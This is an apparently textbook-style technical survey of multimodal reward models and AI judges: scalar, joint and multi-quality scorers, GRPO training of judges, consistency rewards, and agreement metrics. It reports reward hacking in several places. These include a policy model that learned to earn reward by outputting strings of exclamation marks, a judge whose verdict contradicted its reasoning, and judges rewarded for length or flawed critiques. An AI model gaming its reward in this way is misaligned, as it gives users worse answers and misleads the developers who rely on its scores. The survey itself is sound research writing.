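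The judge trained with reinforcement learning had an extra stage of training, so its results aren't directly comparable with the scalar model's. Its biggest leads on Multimodal RewardBench were in safety, at 99.6% against 42.9%, and coding, at 79.6% against 49.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the scalar model lacked suitable training data rather than the ability to judge these subjects. The results of their final model, which had more training data, partly support this. Its safety score rose to 81.5%, but its coding score barely changed, at 50.3%, and its training set had no coding preferences.

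Scalar models are clearly faster. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small policy model that wrote eight responses to each question. BaseReward scored each response once. R1-Reward, the judge in the last row of the table, compared all 56 ordered pairs and reasoned about each, so much of the training time was spent waiting for rewards. The policy model trained with BaseReward did better on seven of nine measures and slightly worse on the other two. On WildVision's test questions, its win rate was 54.0%, compared with 51.4% for the one trained with R1-Reward.

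### Scoring several answers in one pass

Even a scalar model repeats work when it scores several answers to one question, because it processes the image again for each. Yang and colleagues avoid this by putting the image, the question and all the responses into one sequence, with a special token between responses. The model processes this sequence once, and a head converts the hidden state of each response's last token into a score.

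If the scores are r_1 to r_N and people preferred one response, the loss is

loss = −ln(e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_N)))

Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the other three score 1, 0 and 0. The fraction is 7.39 / 12.11, or 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. With only two responses, this loss equals the Bradley-Terry loss.

This design gives up some advantages of scoring responses separately. The model reads from left to right, so the third response's score can depend on the first two. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training, which discourages the model from favoring any position but doesn't guarantee that a response gets the same score in every order. A developer also can't store a score and compare it with one for a new response, because each score may depend on the other responses in its sequence.

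The main model starts from Molmo2-4B and is trained on 436,000 examples, about a third of which have more than two responses. It averaged 71.2% over six image and video tests, ahead of GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, at 69.5%. But the two models differed much more on individual tests. On 240 questions about images where the judge had to pick the response that people ranked best out of four, the model was right 62.5% of the time and GPT-5 87.1%. GPT-5 had written some of the candidate responses, which may have helped it if people also liked those responses.

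To isolate the effect of joint scoring, Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate scorers on the same 73,000 examples:

| Backbone | Scoring | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF test set | Best of four, images | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Joint | 62.1% | 88.8% | 52.5% | 64.8% |
| Molmo2-4B | Separate | 57.7% | 64.7% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Joint | 63.6% | 84.7% | 58.8% | 65.1% |
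| Qwen3-VL-4B | Separate | 67.4% | 88.8% | 49.6% | 63.0% |

With Qwen3-VL, separate scoring was better on both tests of image pairs, while joint scoring was 9 points better at finding the best of four. The overall gap was much larger with Molmo2, but the separate scorer was a weak baseline. It averaged 54.0%, below the 59.7% of the original Molmo2-4B, which wrote its verdicts without training as a judge.

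Yang and colleagues didn't include BaseReward, which would have been a stronger comparison. On the three tests that both projects report, BaseReward scores within about 1.4 points of the main joint model, which has a smaller backbone. Joint scoring therefore hasn't shown a clear advantage over the best separate scorers in accuracy on pairs.

The joint model's speed advantage is easier to establish. Scoring two responses jointly was about 1.9 times as fast as scoring them separately. For four responses, joint scoring was about twice as fast with images and up to 3.9 times as fast with video. The speedup is larger with video because video takes up most of the sequence, and the joint model processes it only once.

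Yang and colleagues then used each kind of scorer to train a policy model, Molmo2-4B, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards each response according to how it compares with others to the same question. The joint scorer raised the policy model's win rate on WildVision from 54.6% to 60.2%, while the separate scorer raised it to 55.8%. On LLaVA-Bench, another test of open-ended answers, the score rose from 92.4 to 97.0 with the joint scorer and fell to 91.6 with the separate one. GPT-4 judged both tests, so the results don't directly measure human preference.

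The results with the separate scorer were the best of four attempts. In two of the others, the policy model learned to earn reward without giving better answers, and in one of these it ended up answering every input with a string of exclamation marks. Yang and colleagues blame the instability on separate scoring, but their comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the separate scorer was less accurate, as it had been in the earlier test with this backbone.

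### Splitting the number into qualities

A single score doesn't show whether an answer lost points for miscounting objects or for faulty reasoning. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) score 21 qualities separately, such as object counting, object location and privacy. Their model, VL-MDR, has three heads on a Qwen2.5-VL 7B backbone. One uses the image and question to choose the three most relevant qualities, another gives each a weight, and the third scores the answer on all 21. The overall score is the weighted average of the scores for the chosen three.

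For the toy train, suppose the model chooses to score counting, location and attributes such as colour, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the four-car description scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, its overall score is 0.85. If the six-car description scores 0.1 for counting and the same on the other two, its overall score is 0.45. A developer can see that the whole difference comes from the count.

For training, three large vision-language models labelled existing preference pairs by quality. Chen and colleagues kept the 321,000 pairs on which the three agreed with one another and with the original label. They also trained simpler versions on the same 200,000 pairs to see what each part of the design contributed:

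| Version | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.6% |
| 21 qualities, without labels for which response is better on each | 68.7% |
| 7 broader qualities | 67.1% |
| 21 qualities, all used every time | 69.8% |
| Full model | 70.8% |

Splitting the score improved accuracy and made the score easier to inspect. But about two-thirds of the gain appeared even without labels comparing the responses on each quality, and in that version nothing forces the "counting" score to measure counting. The full model has these labels, but they often do little to help it tell the qualities apart, because in 64.3% of the original examples the same response won on all three qualities and overall. The benchmark checks only the overall verdict, so it can't confirm that each score measures what its name suggests.

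Chen and colleagues also timed several judges of similar size on VL-RewardBench, using the same chip:

| Judge | Output | GPU-hours | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | Text | 0.423 | 44.0% |
| UnifiedReward | Text | 0.399 | 66.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Text, with long reasoning | 0.518 | 71.8% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | One number | 0.273 | 68.6% |
| VL-MDR | Scores for 21 qualities | 0.218 | 71.8% |

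VL-MDR matched UnifiedReward-Think's accuracy while taking 42% as long. This test compared only pairs of answers, so the time saved would be greater when a system chooses among many answers and the text judge compares every pair.

Written critiques can explain a verdict in more detail than three scores can, but they aren't necessarily better evidence of how the judge reached it. Lin and colleagues' self-trained judge sometimes chose the right response but gave an irrelevant reason.

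### Training the head without annotators

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported a scalar reward model trained without human preferences and without changing its backbone. They took human-written captions for web images and used a program to make a worse version of each. The program might change "a red fence" to "a blue fence", shuffle the sentences, or replace the ending with part of another image's caption. They labelled each pair on the assumption that the original was better. Building 22,000 pairs took ten seconds on one processor core.

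A frozen Qwen3-VL model processes each caption with its image, and the head multiplies the average hidden state of the caption's tokens by a list of weights, w. For the smallest backbone, this list has only 2,048 numbers, and they are all that training changes. Each batch contains eight originals and eight altered captions, and the loss compares every original with every altered one:

loss = (1/64) × Σ_i Σ_j −ln(sigmoid(0.1 × (s_i⁺ − s_j⁻)))

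Here s_i⁺ is the score of original i and s_j⁻ is the score of altered caption j. Because the backbone is frozen, Li and colleagues can work out what the head should learn. Let d be the hidden state of an original minus that of an altered caption. With a standard penalty on large weights, of strength λ, the loss has a single minimum, at

w = (0.1/λ) × average of [sigmoid(−0.1 × w · d) × d]

The sigmoid term is largest for pairs that the head ranks wrongly, so w is an average of the differences between original and altered captions, weighted towards those pairs. The head therefore gives higher scores for whatever distinguishes the originals from the altered captions. That includes the right colour if the program changes colours, and it can include length if the program also shortens captions. The optimiser that Li and colleagues used doesn't minimise exactly this loss, so the formula is only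 a guide to the trained heads.

In one failed experiment, they trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, because it had learned to tell human writing from a model's, and both responses in each of the benchmark's pairs came from models. Using pairs that differ in only one detail avoids this problem because the author and style stay the same.

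Taking hidden states from an intermediate layer instead of the last one also raised accuracy by 5.8 points in a test with the 4-billion-parameter backbone. Li and colleagues chose the layer using Multimodal RewardBench's labels, so only the other two benchmarks in the table are independent tests. MMRB2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, also covers generated and edited images.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MMRB2 |
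|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B with trained head | 72.4% | 73.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, writing its verdict | – | – | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 72.8% | 59.7% |

The head's lead over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench comes entirely from the hallucination pairs, where the head scored 81.0% and GPT-4o scored 67.6%. These pairs most closely resemble the altered captions. GPT-4o did better on general questions and reasoning. On MMRB2, the same backbone was 4.7 points more accurate when it wrote its verdict than when it scored through the head, so the head doesn't capture everything the backbone can judge.

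Li and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter backbone to compare 15,000 pairs made by changing one word in a caption with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. On the VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V, a head trained on the altered captions with the backbone frozen scored 74.7%, and one trained on RLAIF-V scored 67.2%. The altered captions were much longer, so the first head was trained on more than twice as much text. Training the whole model on RLAIF-V, instead of only a head, raised the score to 72.7%, so the advantage of altered captions applies mostly to frozen models. Training only the head took about a thousandth of the computing needed to fine-tune the whole model, not counting the backbone's processing of the examples.

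A score without written reasons can be misleading. On the safety and bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 99.8%, while the head on the 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 18.7%. Li and colleagues traced the gap to the smaller model's tendency to favour shorter responses and the larger model's tendency to favour longer ones, so neither result had much to do with safety. They also found that a head's benchmark rank didn't predict how useful it was for choosing among a policy model's answers.

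### Judging by a new criterion

If a judge writes its verdict, a user can tell it in the prompt to favor answers that suit a child. The judge may not follow the instruction well, as *Multi-Crit* found with judges trained on overall preferences, but its critique can show whether it considered the child. A scalar reward model can receive the same instruction, but if its training pairs never connected different instructions with different preferences, it has not been trained to change its scores to match. None of the experiments with scalar models described here tested this directly.

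VL-MDR partly solves this, because a developer could change the weights of its 21 qualities by hand, for instance to judge only counting. Changing the weights wouldn't help a developer judge suitability for children, which isn't one of the 21. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may miss criteria that matter in particular fields.

Otherwise, the developer has to train the model again. This can take very little compute if the backbone is frozen. After storing the hidden states, Li and colleagues trained heads with 540 combinations of settings in about nine minutes on one GPU. Finding pairs that differ on the new criterion is harder. A program can change a colour or a number in a caption, but making an explanation less suitable for a child probably takes a person or another language model.

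## What does reinforcement learning add to judge training?

A judge trained by imitation learns to reproduce critiques that another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning, and a program rewards it when its final verdict matches the label, so the training data needs labels but no critiques. In two experiments that started from the same vision-language model, reinforcement learning produced more accurate judges than imitation on similar data. However, the basic reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn it with bad reasoning.

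### Throwing away GPT's reasons

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (August 2025) describes a judge trained on LLaVA-Critic's 40,000 preference pairs. The researchers deleted GPT-4o's reasons and the lists of criteria, keeping only the image, the question, the two responses and the label, because they wanted the judge to work out how to compare responses itself. This removes only part of GPT's influence, because GPT-4V labelled about 25,000 of the pairs and training still rewards the judge for agreeing with those labels.

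Training starts from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with no imitation stage. The prompt tells the model to reason first and then give its verdict in a box, either the number of the better response or a sentence saying that the two are equally good. The reward is

reward = 0.9 × preference + 0.1 × format

The preference reward is 1 if the verdict exactly matches the label and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the output has the required layout. In that layout, a correct verdict earns a total reward of 1 and a wrong verdict earns 0.1.

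In the toy train example, any reasoning that ends by choosing the four-car description earns the full reward. That reasoning could include a count of the cars, or only a remark that the other description is repetitive. Imitation would train the judge to reproduce GPT-4o's critique word by word.

### A group of eight verdicts

To turn rewards into changes to the model, LLaVA-Critic-R1 uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge evaluates the same pair several times, with some randomness so that its outputs differ. Each judgement then gets an advantage, which measures how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

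A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge evaluates the train descriptions eight times, always in the right layout, and is right six times. The mean reward is 0.775 and the standard deviation is 0.39:

| Verdict | Judgements | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-car description is better | 6 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Six-car description is better | 2 | 0.1 | −1.73 |

Training makes the six correct judgements more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. The rarer result gets the larger adjustment, so if only two of the eight had been right, each of those two would have had an advantage of +1.73.

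GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. For each judgement, training maximises

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) × A) − β × KL

The ratio is the judgement's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If δ is 0.2, raising a correct judgement's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further in that update. KL measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

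If all eight judgements earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, so easy pairs waste computation. Pairs that the judge always gets wrong can do harm. If all eight verdicts are wrong and one judgement also has a bad layout, the other seven get an advantage of +0.38, so training reinforces wrong judgements because their layout is correct. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) avoided this by skipping any pair for which every sampled verdict was wrong.

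### Reinforcement learning against imitation

The researchers behind *LLaVA-Critic-R1* also trained the same starting model by imitation, using LLaVA-Critic's full set of 113,000 judgements with GPT-4o's reasons. They tried three versions, which differ in how much of the model the training changes, and then applied reinforcement learning to each. The ranges below cover the three versions:

| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF test set | Average |
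|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Imitation, 113,000 judgements | 51.6–52.5 | 71.5–72.9 | 61.9–62.5 |
| Imitation, 40,000 pairs only | 51.9 | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 55.6 | 69.6 | 62.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 56.8–57.9 | 71.2–77.0 | 64.5–67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 61.5 | 74.7 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by 6.8 points, while imitation raised it by at most 1.2. A control model trained with only a format reward learned to reason before answering but got no feedback on its verdicts, and it gained 1.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding correct verdicts.

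The researchers recommend imitation followed by reinforcement learning for a model that will only judge, because one version of this recipe scored 77.0 on the MM-RLHF test. This is weak support for the recommendation, since the test has only 170 pairs and that version beat reinforcement learning alone by about four pairs. On the much larger VL-RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone scored 3.6 points higher than the best version of the recipe.

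Learning to answer questions doesn't make a model a better judge. ThinkLite-VL is Qwen2.5-VL 7B after reinforcement learning on 70,000 questions with known answers, and its judging average was 57.2, about four points below the untrained model's. Three similar models also judged worse than the model they started from. Judge training brought ThinkLite-VL up to 64.9, still short of the 68.1 from judge training alone. In the opposite order, training the finished judge to answer questions lowered its average from 68.1 to 62.9. (Judge training did improve the model's own answers.)

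### Imitation as a warm-up

Several other projects use imitation before reinforcement learning. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports the effect of each stage of UnifiedReward-Think's training. The model is first trained to imitate 5,000 judgements of generated pictures, with reasoning by GPT-4o. It then judges a large set of pairs and is trained only on its judgements that reached the right verdict. The pairs it got wrong are used in the last stage, GRPO with eight judgements per pair.

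| Stage | VL-RewardBench | Hallucination pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5% | 58.1% |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 66.9% | 56.7% |
| After imitating its own correct judgements | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| After GRPO | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no reasoning | 69.0% | 59.1% |

The researchers credit GRPO with the largest gains, but on this test the middle stage added more, both in overall accuracy (5.2 points versus 1.7) and on hallucinations (8.2 versus 7.8). The middle stage resembles reinforcement learning in that the judge learns from its own outputs, and the label determines which ones it learns from.

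Reasoning seems to matter more during training than afterwards. GRPO without reasoning raised UnifiedReward's score by just 1.5 points. But when the fully trained judge gave its verdict without written reasoning, it scored 73.1%, 0.7 points lower than with reasoning. A developer who needs many verdicts could therefore leave the reasoning out and lose little accuracy.

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 pairs, about half of them with human labels from MM-RLHF. GPT-4o had up to three attempts to reach each pair's label by reasoning, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B learned to imitate that reasoning. Reinforcement learning then used only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed more than one attempt or had failed all three times. Some of those pairs may be hard because their labels are wrong, in which case the judge is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

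Judges trained by imitation alone scored 64.8% on VL-RewardBench, and adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 71.9%. Accuracy on hallucinations rose from 72.3% to 85.7%. The paper's scalar reward model, trained on the same pairs, scored only 56.4%. This was a weak baseline, since a comparable scalar model in the later BaseReward experiments beat R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench.

A standard algorithm, Reinforce++, failed completely on this task. After about 150 steps the judge wrote garbled text until it hit the length limit. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes:

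- **Very large ratios.** Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.00005 to 0.90 between updates, and its advantage is −1. The ratio is about 19,930. Clipping doesn't help, because the formula takes the minimum, and −19,930 is lower than the clipped value.
- **Very large advantages.** Reinforce++ compares each judgement with the whole batch. If 255 verdicts are right and one is wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −16.

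Their version keeps the ratio between 1/1,000 and 1,000 and ignores any judgement whose advantage is beyond ±3. Accuracy fell to 67.4% without the limit on the ratio and to 69.0% without the advantage filter. However, if rewards were only 0 and 1, the filter would discard every wrong verdict once more than 90% of a batch was right, so the judge would stop learning from its mistakes.

Taking the majority verdict of 15 judgements raised R1-Reward's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.9% to 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 was right for almost every pair, which they see as potential to classify all pairs perfectly. But 15 coin flips would include at least one right verdict 99.997% of the time, so finding one among 15 judgements is very little evidence of the judge's ability.

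### What if the label is a score?

A pairwise label suits this kind of reward because there are only two or three possible verdicts, and a program can check for an exact match. Scores suit it less well, because if the label is 85 out of 100, an exact-match reward gives a score of 84 no more credit than a score of 20.

One solution is partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reward could be

reward = 1 − |score − label| / 9

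The reward depends on how far the judge's score is from the label, which the imitation loss does not measure. If the label is 9, a score of 8 earns a reward of 0.89 and a score of 2 earns 0.22. But if most labels are 7 or 8, a judge can earn nearly the full reward by always writing 7.

In MJ1, the judge gives each of the two responses a score from 1 to 10, with no ties, and earns the reward if the preferred response scores higher. This lets developers train a judge to write scores using only ordinary preference pairs. However, the reward doesn't determine what each score means, since scores of 9 and 8 earn as much as 3 and 2.

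Yes-or-no questions are the simplest case, because the judge's answers can be scored by exact matching. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained a judge at Meta on six such tasks. The judge decides whether an image matches a text (two datasets), is safe, looks natural, makes sense and has good technical quality. All six tasks involve judging images rather than answers about images. Training started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and used GRPO with 20 judgements per example.

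They then tested the judges on pairs of images, a format that none of them had seen in training. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the six tasks in the first column:

| Judge | Six training tasks | Pairs: match with text | Pairs: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Imitation, one judge per task | 78.2 | – | – |
| Imitation, one judge for all tasks | 79.9 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
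| Reinforcement learning, one judge per task | 79.9 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, one judge for all tasks | 79.7 | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Wu and colleagues' multi-task judge, which they describe as the best overall, averages no higher than the multi-task imitation judge on the training tasks. It scored slightly higher on matching images with text but clearly lower on safety, at 85.2 against 89.5.

In the new pairwise format, the imitation judge scored far below the untrained model on safety, while the judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 9 points above it. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges trained by imitation memorise the format of the task, while those trained with reinforcement learning learn the underlying criteria. Another possible explanation, based on their prompts, is that the imitation judges learned to answer with a single word, whereas the others learned to reason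 first. An imitation judge trained on written reasons might have done better with pairs, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Rewarding consistency

While training R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the judge sometimes argued that Response 2 was better and then answered "1". If the label was also 1, this earned the full reward, so training taught the judge that its reasoning and its verdict needn't agree. They added a second model, an untrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to check whether the verdict followed from the reasoning. The reward became

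reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

If the output has the right layout, a correct verdict scores 2 when it follows from the reasoning and 1.5 when it contradicts it. A wrong verdict scores 0.5 either way, so the judge gains nothing by arguing consistently for the wrong response. The checker tests only whether the reasoning and the verdict agree. A judge that miscounts the cars in both descriptions but picks the right one still passes if its reasoning supports that choice.

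MJ1 adds a reward for consistency when the two responses swap places. Its judge has to work through five steps:

1. Describe what the images show.
2. List the claims each response makes.
3. Check each claim against the description.
4. Compare the responses on criteria for the task.
5. Score both responses.

The order matters because models tend to pay less attention to an image as they write more text. Kumar and colleagues therefore have the judge start by recording what it sees. In the toy train example, the judge would write that there are four cars before turning to the wrong description, which has six.

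To test for position bias, a program swaps the two responses and every mention of them in the first three steps, and the judge redoes the last two steps. The judge earns 1 point if it still prefers the same response after the swap, in addition to 1 point for a correct verdict and up to 0.2 for format. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the judge chose Response A about twice as often as Response B, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it chose the two nearly equally often.

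Swapping the answers' positions can't expose a false observation, because the judge's description of the image carries over into the second run. If the judge wrongly writes that the train has six cars, it will probably prefer the six-car answer in both positions and be consistently wrong. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk they call "consistency theater", in which a judge writes coherent observations unrelated to the image. They think this would be difficult to keep up but don't rule it out.

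On MMRB2, MJ1 reached 77.0%, compared with 58.5% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. Accuracy rose by at least 16 points in all four categories, including responses that mix text and pictures, for which Kumar and colleagues list no training data. They don't report how much of this came from the five steps, the consistency reward or the initial imitation stage. In a test on the untrained model with 500 pairs per category, the five-step prompt alone raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning, though the second gain is small enough to be chance. Most of MJ1's improvement must therefore come from training.

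### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time. GRPO gives every token in a judgement the same advantage, so a lucky guess reinforces all the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning is flawed. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards good reasoning.

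Bad reasons that are unrelated to the label precede wrong verdicts about as often as right ones, so their effects tend to cancel out, though they slow training down. Reasons that happen to correlate with the label are more dangerous. If the better response in the training data is usually the longer one, praising length earns a reward more often than not, and the judge learns to do it.

Judges can reach the right verdict but give a flawed critique, a problem researchers have measured mainly in text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of people who had judged the same responses. Among the cases examined for this problem, the verdict was right but the critique was flawed in 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning. These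 figures may be somewhat high, because a critique counted as flawed if it didn't resemble the human one, and a judge can find a valid reason that the person left out.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two OpenAI models judged the same pair of responses. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Response A broke the limit and never named the product, and both o3 and o3-mini correctly preferred Response B. o3 checked the length and identified the missing name. o3-mini cited B's emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" in its favour, without checking whether the heading was true. o3 gave three of the four reasons that a human expert gave, and o3-mini gave none. A reward based only on the verdict would score the two judgements equally.

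Their remedy is to multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict earns zero however good the reasons are. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them with the human's. Suppose the human gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons, which is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

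Training on verdicts alone reduced the judge's agreement with human reasons. The combined reward instead raised agreement from 25% to 37%, and also improved the verdicts by 3 points on one text benchmark and 7 on another. Better reasons can therefore help a judge reach the right verdict, at least for text.

This method needs human critiques, which are expensive. One way to avoid them is to plant errors, so that a program knows what a good critique should mention. Zhang, Lei and colleagues, in *Critic-V*, did this for images. GPT-4o inserted between one and five false details into a correct answer, and three vision-language models wrote critiques of the result. The main part of each critique's score compares the set of planted errors, G, with the set of errors the critique reports, C:

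Jaccard(G, C) = number of errors in both sets / number in either set

In one example, a man and his dog share a meal at a small table. GPT-4o added three false details: a gourmet meal, a robot waiter and VIP treatment for dogs. A critique that finds two of them but also objects to something true scores 2/4, or 0.5. One that finds all three and objects to nothing else scores 1. False objections lower the score, so a critic can't do well by objecting to everything. A rating by GPT-4o makes up the rest of the total score.

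The scores turn the critiques into preference pairs, 29,012 examples in all. Zhang and colleagues used them to train Qwen2-VL 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better critique more likely relative to the worse one, using a loss of the same form as Bradley-Terry:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × [ln(P(better) / P_ref(better)) − ln(P(worse) / P_ref(worse))])

P is the probability the model being trained assigns to the critique, and P_ref is the probability it assigned before training. This method uses a fixed set of critiques, whereas in GRPO the critic generates new ones during training.

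Critic-V's training signal thus depends on what a critique says, whereas LLaVA-Critic-R1's depends only on which response the judge picks. The two are hard to compare because Critic-V writes advice that a model uses to revise its answer, and the paper measures the accuracy of the revised answers rather than agreement with preferences. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 61.4% on its own, 63.4% when it revised its answers using its own untrained critiques, and 73.2% with the trained critic. A critic that spots the errors GPT-4o planted may still miss the mistakes a policy model makes naturally, a weakness that planted errors also had in preference pairs.

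*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies preferences between critiques to judges that also give a verdict, again for text. Sun, Bai and colleagues sample several judgements of the same pair of answers and assess whether each justification is valid and supports its verdict, without using a human reference critique. When two judgements reach the same correct verdict, they prefer the one with the stronger justification, whereas a verdict-only reward would give both the same advantage. The method raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both answer orders by up to 14.8 points.

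## How is a judge tested against human preferences?

Researchers test whether a judge agrees with people by giving it responses that people have already judged and comparing its verdicts with theirs. The result depends on how researchers measure agreement, how they choose the responses, and what the labels record. In two of the three most widely used tests, most labels record which response is accurate rather than which one people like better.

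### Agreement on scores and rankings

When a person and a judge score the same responses, researchers usually report the Pearson correlation. Suppose both score four responses from 1 to 5:

| Response | Person's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

The person's average is 3 and the judge's is 4. For each response, multiply the person's distance from 3 by the judge's distance from 4, then add up the results:

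(−2 × −1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 4

The squared distances add up to 10 for the person and 2 for the judge. Dividing 4 by the square root of 10 × 2 gives a correlation of 0.89.

This correlation is high, even though the judge gave the two worst responses two points too many. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it doesn't measure how generous a judge is overall. If the judge gave every response a 4, the correlation would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

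*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al.) calculated the correlation separately for each of 14 datasets. GPT-4V had the highest average, 0.490, ranging from 0.185 on a dataset of web tasks to 0.645 on charts. Google's Gemini averaged 0.304. These figures date from early 2024 and are now only of historical interest, since OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4V.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 lengthen responses without changing their intent. On a five-point scale, the scores GPT-4V gave rose by an average of 0.6 points, and those Gemini gave rose by 0.75. The human annotators were told to ignore length, so a judge that rewards length should agree with them somewhat less.

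Kendall's tau compares two rankings, for example of models from best to worst. It is the number of pairs the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. LLaVA-Critic's tau of 0.911 with GPT-4o, over 13 models, corresponds to three or four of the 78 pairs being in opposite orders.

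*MLLM-as-a-Judge* uses another measure when a judge ranks several responses to one prompt. It is the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one ranking into the other, divided by the ranking's length. GPT-4V averaged 0.361, where 0 is a perfect match. This measure suits rankings badly because it can give a small mistake and a large one the same score. If the human ranking is A, B, C, D, a judge that swaps the top two responses (B, A, C, D) and one that swaps the best and worst (D, B, C, A) are both two replacements away, for a distance of 0.5. Kendall's tau is 0.67 for the first and −0.67 for the second.

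### Agreement on pairs

For pairs, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of the judge's verdicts that match the labels. Accuracy depends on whether tied pairs are included. Suppose people judge ten pairs and call two of them ties. The judge picks the right winner in six of the other eight but names a winner in both tied pairs. Its accuracy is 60% if the tied pairs are included and 75% if they are left out.

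In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4V agreed with human preferences 63.6% of the time with ties and 77.3% without. The second figure is higher partly because a random guess is right half the time when there are two possible verdicts, compared with a third of the time when there are three.

Chen and colleagues also showed people GPT-4V's judgements and asked whether they agreed. On ten of the datasets, people accepted 79.3% of its pairwise judgements, but only 68.3% matched the verdicts people had given independently. Approval is an easier standard because someone may accept a reasonable verdict they wouldn't have reached alone.

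A judge's agreement with people is also limited by how consistently it repeats its own judgements. Chen and colleagues ran each judgement six times and checked whether more than half of the results were identical. For GPT-4V, they were in 67.5% of pairwise comparisons, 61.1% of scores and 41.8% of rankings.

#### Overall and macro accuracy

When a test has several categories, overall accuracy counts every item equally, while macro accuracy averages the category scores. Suppose a judge gets 80% of 90 easy items right and 40% of 10 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 76%, and its macro accuracy is 60%.

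*VL-RewardBench* reports both overall and macro accuracy because 60% of its pairs are about hallucinations. The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen and colleagues list Skywork-VL Reward, a scalar model, at 73.0% overall and 68.8% macro. UnifiedReward-Think scores lower on overall accuracy (71.5%) but higher on macro accuracy (71.8%).

Published tables don't always keep the two apart. *MM-RLHF* lists its own reward model's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench in the same column as other models' macro accuracy. On Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4o has three different "overall" results from the same set of category scores:

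- 71.5% on the full test.
- 72.8% on the public part, as Li and colleagues recalculated it.
- 70.8% in *Learning What Matters*, which matches the unweighted average of the seven public categories.

A new judge at 72% could therefore be ahead of GPT-4o or behind it, depending on which figure its developers use.

#### Getting every pair right

The MM-RLHF test also reports Acc+, the share of prompts for which the judge gets every pair right. Four ranked responses to one prompt make six pairs. A judge that gets five of the six right on every prompt has an accuracy of 83% and an Acc+ of 0%. Acc+ is therefore sensitive to mistakes on responses of similar quality, such as the third-best and fourth-best.

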